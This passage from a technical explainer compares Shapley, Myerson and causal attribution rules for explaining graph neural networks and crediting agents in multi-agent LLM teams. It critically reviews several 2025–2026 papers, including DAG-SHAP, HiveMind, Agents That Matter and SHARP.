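In the towns' restricted game, for example, A adds 60 if only B is present and 90 if both B and C are. The integral of 60t(1 − t) + 90t² is 10 + 30 = 40, which is A's Myerson value. With a tensor network, we can calculate the integral exactly from a few values of t, without querying the original model again.

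Heidari and Rabusseau also used the substitute to compute Myerson values for molecules. They could check these against exact values for only three molecules, each with fewer than 15 atoms:

| Atoms | Cosine similarity to exact values | Time with substitute | Time for exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.988 | 0.76 s | 168.9 s |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.05 s | 1.6 s |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.66 s | 89.3 s |

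The mean similarity is 0.965, where 1 means that the two sets of values are proportional. The smallest molecule had the worst result, although the substitute predicted its coalition worths very accurately. Three molecules are too few to show how reliable the method is. Even a perfect match would only show that the method computes the Myerson value correctly, not that this value explains the network well.

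Accuracy also depends on how absent atoms are handled. On 15 small molecules, the similarity for ordinary Shapley values was 0.9999 when absent atoms were given average features and 0.989 when they were deleted. For interactions between pairs, deletion lowered the similarity from 0.991 to 0.886. Deleting an atom changes the routes messages can take, which makes the worths harder to predict.

The method worked less well on a graph transformer, a network in which every node can attend directly to every other. For six molecules, the substitute explained only about half the variation in coalition worths, compared with more than 90% for message-passing networks. The similarity to exact Shapley values was still 0.915 after tuning. The explanations were more spread across each molecule and included more interactions between distant atoms, which supports the concern that a model's interactions need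 not follow the bonds.

GraphSHAP-IQ, which Heidari and Rabusseau use for comparison, relies on the structure of the network itself. In a message-passing network with L layers, each node's final state depends only on nodes within L links, so the method considers only coalitions inside those neighbourhoods. For one molecule of 41 atoms, it needed 86,319 model evaluations instead of about 2.2 trillion. It still computes the ordinary Shapley value exactly, so it doesn't require a new definition of fairness. But the amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood, and the method ran out of memory on four large protein graphs that TN-SHAP-G could handle.

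### Causes before effects

When some features cause others, an analyst can restrict the order in which features are added. Asymmetric Shapley Values average only over orders in which every cause comes before its effects. If the n features form a single causal chain, only one order is left, so the calculation needs the worths of only n + 1 coalitions.

Suppose a lender's model multiplies education by pay and ignores job grade. Education affects job grade, which affects pay. All three are measured as differences from a typical applicant, and

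$$J=E+u_J,\qquad P=J+u_P,\qquad f=E\times P$$

where $u_J$ and $u_P$ are the parts of job grade J and pay P that their causes do not explain. An applicant has E = 1, J = 2 and P = 3, so the score is 3. For simplicity, let anything not yet fixed be 0 for the typical applicant, instead of averaging over a population.

The only permitted order is education (E), job grade (J), then pay (P). Setting E to 1 raises job grade and pay to 1, so the score becomes 1. Setting J to 2 raises pay and the score to 2, and setting P to 3 raises the score to 3. Each feature gets 1, including job grade, which the model never uses directly. These attributions describe how the score built up over the applicant's career, but they would be a poor guide to the model's formula.

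Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that education always comes first and so gets no credit for its effect in combination with the rest of job grade and pay. Their method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to the links of the causal graph instead. Fixing a link sets the value that passes along it and leaves the feature's other links unchanged. If Π is the set of permitted orders of the links, the credit for link e is

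$$\Psi(e)=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big(f\mid \text{links up to and including } e \text{ fixed}\big)-\mathbb{E}\big(f\mid \text{links before } e \text{ fixed}\big)\Big]$$

A feature's credit is the sum over its outgoing links, and every link into a feature must come before the links out of it. In the lending example, education has one link to job grade and another directly to the score. The first must come before the links from job grade to pay and from pay to the score, but the direct link can come at any point:

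| Place of education's direct link | Education to job grade | Job grade to pay | Pay to score | Education to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Education therefore gets 1.75, job grade 0.5 and pay 0.75. Other rules divide the same score differently:

| Rule | Education | Job grade | Pay |
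|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, ignoring causes | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Causal effects, all feature orders | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Asymmetric Shapley Values | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DAG-SHAP | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

DAG-SHAP gives education credit for its combined effect with pay, as intended. To do so, it has to score an applicant whose career reflects an education value of 1 while the model's education input is still 0. Asymmetric Shapley Values avoid such contradictory inputs because each step describes a possible applicant.

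DAG-SHAP's results can also depend on links that have no effect. Adding a link from job grade to the score changes the number of permitted orders, even though the model ignores job grade. Education then gets 1.8, job grade about 0.47 and pay about 0.73. The precedence value for hierarchies has the same weakness.

Sun and colleagues compare eight methods on four properties and find that only theirs has all four. But they chose the properties, so the comparison explains the method's aims better than it tests them. In one of their examples, a feature that causes another receives a credit of 1.5, and the feature it affects receives 0.5. They calculate these credits by measuring the output from 0, but their definition requires measuring it from its average, which is 1 in this example. Measuring from the average gives each feature 0.5, the same as under Asymmetric Shapley Values.

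Both causal methods also depend on a correct causal graph, and the credit can change with the constraints an analyst chooses, as in the census income example.

### Separating faithfulness from a preference for connected answers

A convincing test needs models whose workings are known in advance. Researchers could build two sets of models for the same graphs, one in which the prediction depends on a connected motif and another in which it depends on two nodes several links apart, like the model that needs both nitro groups.

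They would then compute exact Shapley and Myerson values for both sets, using the same replacement for absent nodes and the same rule for selecting the most important nodes. The score should count correctly identified nodes, whether or not they are connected. If Myerson's restriction makes explanations more faithful, it should raise the score on the first set without lowering it on the second. If it raises the score on the first set but lowers it on the second, it mainly favours connected answers.

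Two further checks would help explain any advantage. The first is to give the explanation method a randomly rewired graph while leaving the model's own input unchanged. If the advantage remains, it cannot come from the true structure. The second is to train the models on graphs with missing nodes, so that disconnected inputs are familiar. If the advantage then disappears, it probably came from avoiding unfamiliar inputs, and better training would be an alternative to changing the value. The ablation by Bui and colleagues comes closest to this design because it changes the index while keeping the search the same, but it includes only connected motifs.

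## Crediting agents in a team with a fixed workflow

Unlike a graph network, which can still score a molecule with an atom missing, a team of AI agents may produce nothing without its orchestrator, the agent that hands out subtasks and assembles the final answer. A rule that averages over coalitions still needs a worth for every group without the orchestrator. The usual choice is zero, which largely determines how much credit the orchestrator gets.

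### Viable coalitions in a trading team

The seven agents in HiveMind, the stock-trading system, work in three layers: three analysts, then three outlook agents, then the trader. Xia and colleagues call a coalition viable if it contains a chain of agents leading from an analyst to the trader. In this team, a viable coalition must include the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent. There are seven nonempty sets of analysts and seven of outlook agents, so 49 of the 128 coalitions are viable. The other 79 get a worth of 0.

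The method, DAG-Shapley, applies the Shapley formula to these worths. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links without loops.) It also reuses the agents' outputs. An analyst's report is the same in every coalition, so each analyst runs only once. Each outlook agent runs once for each of the seven sets of analysts, and the trader runs once for each viable coalition. The number of calls to the language model is therefore

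$$3\times 1+3\times 7+1\times 49=73$$

Running every agent again in each of the 128 coalitions it could belong to would take 448 calls in total. Leaving out nonviable coalitions reduces this to 217, and reusing agents' outputs brings the total reduction to 84%. Reuse is exact only if an agent always gives the same output for the same input. Xia and colleagues turned off the model's deliberate randomness, but language models can still vary a little between runs.

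Xia and colleagues report that DAG-Shapley gave the same values as the full Shapley calculation in every case they tested. The two must match if the full calculation also gives 0 to the 79 coalitions, so the match does not show that 0 is the right worth for those coalitions.

They cite Myerson to support the zeros, but his rule is different. No outlook agent connects the trader to a lone analyst, so Myerson's rule would add the trader's solo worth to the analyst's. If a trader with nothing to read bought the stock and held it, its worth would be the Sharpe ratio of that strategy, which ranged from −1.35 to 3.30 in the periods that Xia and colleagues studied. The trader and one outlook agent are directly linked, so Myerson's rule would count whatever they earn together, even though the outlook agent has no reports to read. The two rules agree only if a trader without any analysts would have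 a Sharpe ratio of 0. Myerson's sum is also awkward here because a Sharpe ratio divides return by risk, and adding two such ratios has no clear meaning.

### How the zeros affect the trader

Suppose every viable coalition has a Sharpe ratio of 1.4, so it makes no difference which analysts and outlook agents take part. The trader adds 1.4 if at least one analyst and one outlook agent arrive before it. It arrives before all the analysts with probability 1/4, before all the outlook agents with probability 1/4, and before everyone with probability 1/7. Its chance of completing a viable coalition is therefore

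$$1-\tfrac14-\tfrac14+\tfrac17=\tfrac{9}{14}$$

The trader gets 0.9, and each of the other six agents gets about 0.08.

If the market falls and every viable coalition has a Sharpe ratio of −1.4, the trader gets −0.9 and the other agents get about −0.08 each. HiveMind rewrites the instructions of the agent with the lowest value if that value is below a threshold. The trader therefore goes from being the least likely agent to have its instructions rewritten to the most likely. This is partly fair, since a trader can decline to trade. But the values would be the same if the trader had followed its instructions perfectly and the analysts' reports were all equally bad.

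Averaging only over orders that follow the workflow would make this worse. The trader would always arrive last, and because no coalition earns anything before then, it would get the whole 1.4 or −1.4.

Xia and colleagues tested HiveMind on four technology stocks over one rising and one falling quarter, allowing it to rewrite an agent's instructions every five trading days. The team earned more with rewrites than without them in all eight comparisons. For example, it returned 13.7% instead of 4.4% on Meta in the rising quarter, and lost 21.8% instead of 41.7% on Nvidia in the falling quarter. These results are encouraging for rewriting instructions during use, but they don't show that the Shapley values picked the right agent, because the researchers did not try rewriting an agent chosen at random.

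### Four layouts and four ways to change an agent

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several credit rules on a wider range of teams. The four benchmarks were PlanCraft (crafting objects in a Minecraft-like game), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems). Each team had four or five specialised workers in one of four layouts.

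| Layout | Orchestrator | Who can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | Nobody |
| Decentralised | No | All workers with each other |
| Centralised | Yes | Each worker with the orchestrator only |
| Hybrid | Yes | Everyone with everyone |

All the agents ran on the language model GPT-5.4, and a coalition's worth was the share of tasks it completed. Lu and colleagues removed an agent, asked a language model to predict the effect of removing it, replaced its model with GPT-OSS-120B, or gave it an automatically improved prompt. An agent whose model is replaced keeps its role, prompt and tools. Replacement and prompt optimisation are reference states that keep every role filled, so every coalition can run. An agent's value is the resulting change in the success rate, so a negative value means that the intervention did harm.

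An orchestrator's value depended greatly on whether the researchers removed it or replaced its model. When they removed it, it had the most negative value in every centralised and hybrid team, from −0.16 to −0.34. When they replaced its model, its value was between −0.04 and 0.03. The teams could not work without an orchestrator, but it mattered little which of the two models filled the role.

The coder in the LiveCodeBench teams is the only agent that can write or edit the solution. Removing it gave values of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two layouts without an orchestrator, and replacing its model reduced success in all four layouts. A better prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03. Both the coder and the orchestrator look indispensable when removed, but replacing their models shows that the coder's own ability matters much more.

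### Where the rules have to agree

Lu and colleagues ranked the agents by the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values. The average rank correlations between these rules ranged from 0.76 to 1.0, where 1 means the same ranking. Much of this agreement follows from how they set up the comparison, so it is only weak evidence that the choice of coalitions hardly matters.

The Myerson value equals the Shapley value when every pair of agents is linked, as in the decentralised and hybrid layouts. The independent layout has no links, so under Myerson's usual rule each agent would get credit only for what it achieves alone. Lu and colleagues instead treat all the agents in that layout as linked, which again makes the two values equal. That leaves the centralised layout as the only one with missing links. The two values are still equal there when agents are removed, because a coalition without the orchestrator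 is worth 0 whether it is valued as a whole or as the sum of its parts, and any coalition with the orchestrator is connected.

The Myerson and Shapley values can therefore differ only when somebody replaces the models or improves the prompts of a centralised team, which happens in 8 of the study's 63 settings. The rank correlation in these eight ranged from 0.37 to 1.0 and averaged about 0.67. The Owen value puts all the workers in one group, so it differs from the Shapley value only when there is an orchestrator outside that group. In half of the layouts there is none, and the two values match.

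Even the eight informative settings are hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues define a coalition as the set of agents that have changed. If two workers get new models and the orchestrator keeps its old one, the workers count as disconnected, even though the original orchestrator can still pass messages between them. The Myerson value therefore adds up the effects of replacing each worker alone.

For example, suppose either worker can cover for the other. Replacing one does no harm, but replacing both lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points. The Shapley value attributes 6 points of this drop to each worker. The Myerson value attributes 4 points to each worker and 4 to the orchestrator, although replacing the orchestrator does not change the result. When every role stays filled, all the agents can still cooperate, so there is little reason to use Myerson's restriction.

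Lu and colleagues also used each ranking to choose which agents to change on 200 new tasks. They averaged the success rate over every number of changed agents, from none to all. A typical average was 0.38. The Owen and Myerson rankings averaged within about 0.001 of the Shapley ranking, and leave-one-out was 0.004 below it. The Myerson and Shapley rankings gave identical results in 90% of settings, but in 87% of settings they had to. The averages are also closer together because all rankings give the same result when no agents or all agents are changed.

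### Leave-one-out and spare agents

Leave-one-out does not have to match the Shapley value, so agreement between the two is more informative. Their average rank correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the agents were changed. Leave-one-out also processed 2.2 to 11.9 times less text.

The Shapley value and leave-one-out tended to agree more when the team had an essential agent. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the values with that agent always present, the correlation across the other agents fell by 0.113 on average. In a team of five workers and an orchestrator, a worker adds nothing if it arrives before the orchestrator. Among the arrival orders that remain, the worker comes last in a third. If the orchestrator is always present, the worker comes last in only a fifth of the orders. Leave-one-out measures what an agent adds when it arrives last, so assigning zero to coalitions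 without the orchestrator brings the Shapley value closer to leave-one-out.

The agreement broke down on WorkBench, where two workers had the same role and tools for handling customer records and email. When agents were removed, the rank correlation was 0.50 in the independent layout and only 0.10 in the decentralised one. As with duplicate training data, leave-one-out gave most agents values near zero, while the Shapley value also counted what they added to smaller teams. Leave-one-out still helped save money. Removing the agent it ranked as most dispensable raised success on WorkBench by 3.5 percentage points and reduced the text processed by 26.5%.

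### Predicting the effect of removal

Testing every coalition is expensive. For PlanCraft, running all the coalitions in the four layouts once cost about $705, while asking a language model to predict the results cost about $27. But the predictions for individual tasks were wrong 30% to 52% of the time, usually because the model predicted that a smaller team would succeed when it failed.

Lu and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than assigning every coalition the average success rate. In centralised PlanCraft teams, R² ranged from −39.5 to −11.9 across the four judge models. The judges still ranked the coalitions moderately well, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.80. GPT-5.4 had the worst R². None of detailed scoring instructions, self-criticism or majority voting consistently helped.

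Predictions were accurate for independent teams on LiveCodeBench (R² of at least 0.79). Half of those coalitions lack the coder, so they cannot submit a working solution. A judge can recognise that an essential tool is missing, but analysts need predictions least in such cases.

### A role the team needs and the agent in it

Giving a broken team a worth of 0 can make sense, because the user gets no answer if an orchestrator fails and nothing replaces it. An engineer can use values based on removal to see which failures would do the most damage and decide which agents need a backup. But Lu and colleagues warn that the zeros can mix up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. Their results support this concern, since the orchestrators had the largest effect when removed but little effect when replaced.

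A zero also assumes that the other agents would keep following a workflow that no longer works. On BrowseComp-Plus, the decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams all completed between 42% and 49% of the tasks. The decentralised team had the same kinds of worker but no orchestrator. If the workers in a centralised team could switch to talking to each other when the orchestrator failed, losing it might lower the completion rate by at most 7 percentage points instead of more than 40. The team scores zero because its program has no fallback, so the zero doesn't measure what the workers could do on their own. As with towns A and C, one has to ask what the others would do without the player in the middle.

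Removal is also a poor guide to which agent needs a better prompt. Lu and colleagues gave only one agent its improved prompt and compared ways of selecting that agent. Average success was 44.2% with HiveMind's method, 48.0% with leave-one-out based on the measured effects of the new prompts, and 49.1% with the Shapley value based on the same effects. The difference was largest on WorkBench, where the gain was 4 percentage points with HiveMind's method and 11 with prompt-based leave-one-out.

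The two better rankings had an advantage because they require an improved prompt for every agent before anyone can choose among them, while HiveMind makes its diagnosis first and then rewrites a single prompt. Even so, the result is a good reason to test the planned change itself whenever that is practical.

The effect of replacing an agent depends on the substitute, as it does for model features. In one PlanCraft test, Lu and colleagues used a very small model as the substitute. It could take almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent had much the same effect as removing it. To show how much the original agent adds, the test needs a substitute that can perform the role at a basic level.

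In another test, Lu and colleagues studied a team of medical agents that discuss patients' cases. Replacing the models of three agents raised the team's medical ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents reduced the ethics score by 4.6 points. The team needed their roles, even though other models could fill some of them better.

### Reading contributions from one run

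All these methods except prediction require running the team again with different agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses the record of a single run. A language model divides the agents' messages into pieces of information and identifies which earlier pieces each one depends on. It then works out which groups of agents could have supported each item that earned points.

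In one of their examples, agent A picks out a patient's symptoms and body weight from the medical record. Agent B uses these to diagnose a heart attack and work out that the patient needs half the usual dose of a medicine. Agent C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the record, and agent D combines the diagnosis and dose in a prescription. The diagnosis earns 10 points and the prescription 20.

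Either A and B together or C alone can support the diagnosis. The prescription needs A, B and D, because the dose depends on A and B even if C supplies the diagnosis. A coalition's worth is the number of points its members can support, and the Shapley value of this game is:

| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1.67 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Prescription | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
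| Total | 8.33 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Every coalition now has a worth, although only the full team ran. D alone is worth 0 because its prescription used the work of A and B. But D might have worked out the dose itself if B had been absent, and we can't tell from a record of one run. Jiang and colleagues prove that their value equals the ordinary Shapley value only under demanding conditions. Success must depend only on which agents take part, and the run must reveal every way to succeed. Their values are therefore better evidence of who did the work in a particular run than of what other teams would have achieved.

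The links themselves seem fairly reliable. Jiang and colleagues checked 160 of them by removing the supporting information and rerunning the receiving agent. In 149 cases, the agent became much less likely to produce the information that depended on what was removed. This test can confirm links the method found, but it cannot show how many the method missed.

The researchers tested the values on 50 medical questions that three agents answered independently, and computed exact Shapley values by scoring every combination of answers. The new method's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.81 with the exact ranking, compared with 0.58 for leave-one-out and 0.48 for a language model that estimated the shares directly. It also needed 86% fewer model calls than the exact calculation. The result is good, but the case was easy because no agent relied on another's work. The researchers also excluded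 scoring criteria on which the judge's verdicts varied between repeated runs. In a sample of 206 criteria, the verdicts on at least one coalition varied for 22% of them.

A second test used five-agent workflows in which the agents did rely on each other. The workflows covered meeting summaries, numerical reasoning, legal rules and medical safety. Jiang and colleagues inserted errors into one agent's work at a time and measured how far the score fell. For medium and strong errors, the average rank correlation between an agent's value and the fall in score was 0.87. However, the last agent in each workflow only passed on the answer, so its value and the fall in score were both zero. Without this agent, the average correlation for medium errors is 0.75.

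The method can also miss agents who control the result without adding information. In another workflow, several specialists worked separately, and a final agent merged and formatted their answers. The final agent received little credit, but its errors could ruin the whole result. An orchestrator can be in the same position. If it has a large value under removal but little credit for the information it supplies, the priority is probably to add a backup or check its work more closely.

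### Credit as a training signal

Credit can also be part of the reward when developers train a team. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner and several workers that share one language model. The planner divides a question into subtasks, and the workers search the web or run code to complete them. Training methods often give every agent the same reward when the final answer is correct, including agents who did not help. SHARP adds an individual reward for each worker m:

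$$c_m=R-R_{-m}$$

Here R is 1 if the team's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $R_{-m}$ is the value of R when the worker's reply is hidden. In one example, a worker looked up a historical percentage, and the planner correctly answered 92. With the reply hidden, the planner guessed 85, so the worker earned a credit of 1.

The method's full name refers to Shapley, but this formula is leave-one-out. SHARP never removes the planner, so it does not need a worth for a team without one. With M workers, the planner instead receives a multiple λ of the workers' average positive credit:

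$$c_0=\frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{m}\max(c_m,0)$$

This method rewards a planner for giving workers useful subtasks. It gives the planner no individual credit if two workers find the same answer, because hiding either reply alone does not change the outcome.

The tests used a model with 8 billion parameters. SHARP's average score on four question-answering benchmarks was 32.6, compared with 30.8 for the best of the other methods, which gave every agent the same reward. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the score was 47.0 without individual credit, 47.6 with credit only for the planner, 48.0 with credit only for the workers, and 50.8 with both. Each training batch took about twice as long, but the trained team used about 9% less text to answer a question.

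Even after training, about 83% of the workers received zero credit. Some probably did nothing useful, while others may have found information that a colleague also found.

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose that self-interested agents estimate their own contributions and negotiate payments. In their simplest example, one agent gives up 1 to pull a lever so that another can gain 10, and the two agents split the net gain of 9 equally. But the paper's formula for longer tasks multiplies every Shapley weight by the same number, the loss when an agent leaves the full group. The weights add up to 1, so the total equals that loss, and this method is also leave-one-out. Applied to the lever example, the formula would credit each agent with the whole 9 if neither could gain anything alone.

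A Myerson value would avoid this double counting in reinforcement learning. In a team like SHARP's, each worker is linked only to the planner. Suppose a correct answer needs the planner and either of two workers. SHARP gives all three an individual credit of 0, whereas the Myerson value gives the planner 2/3 and each worker 1/6. Calculating it requires a result for the planner with every possible set of workers, so a team with five workers needs 32 results instead of the 6 that leave-one-out needs. SHARP already doubles the training time, and the extra results would lengthen it considerably.

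It would also bring back the problem with the orchestrator, because the planner would get 2/3 of the credit for every correct answer of this kind, whether it divided the question well or the workers succeeded despite poor instructions. No fairness theorem supports SHARP's formula for the planner, but the formula at least depends on whether the subtasks helped. The experiments did not compare it with a Myerson reward or with a Shapley reward that averages over coalitions.
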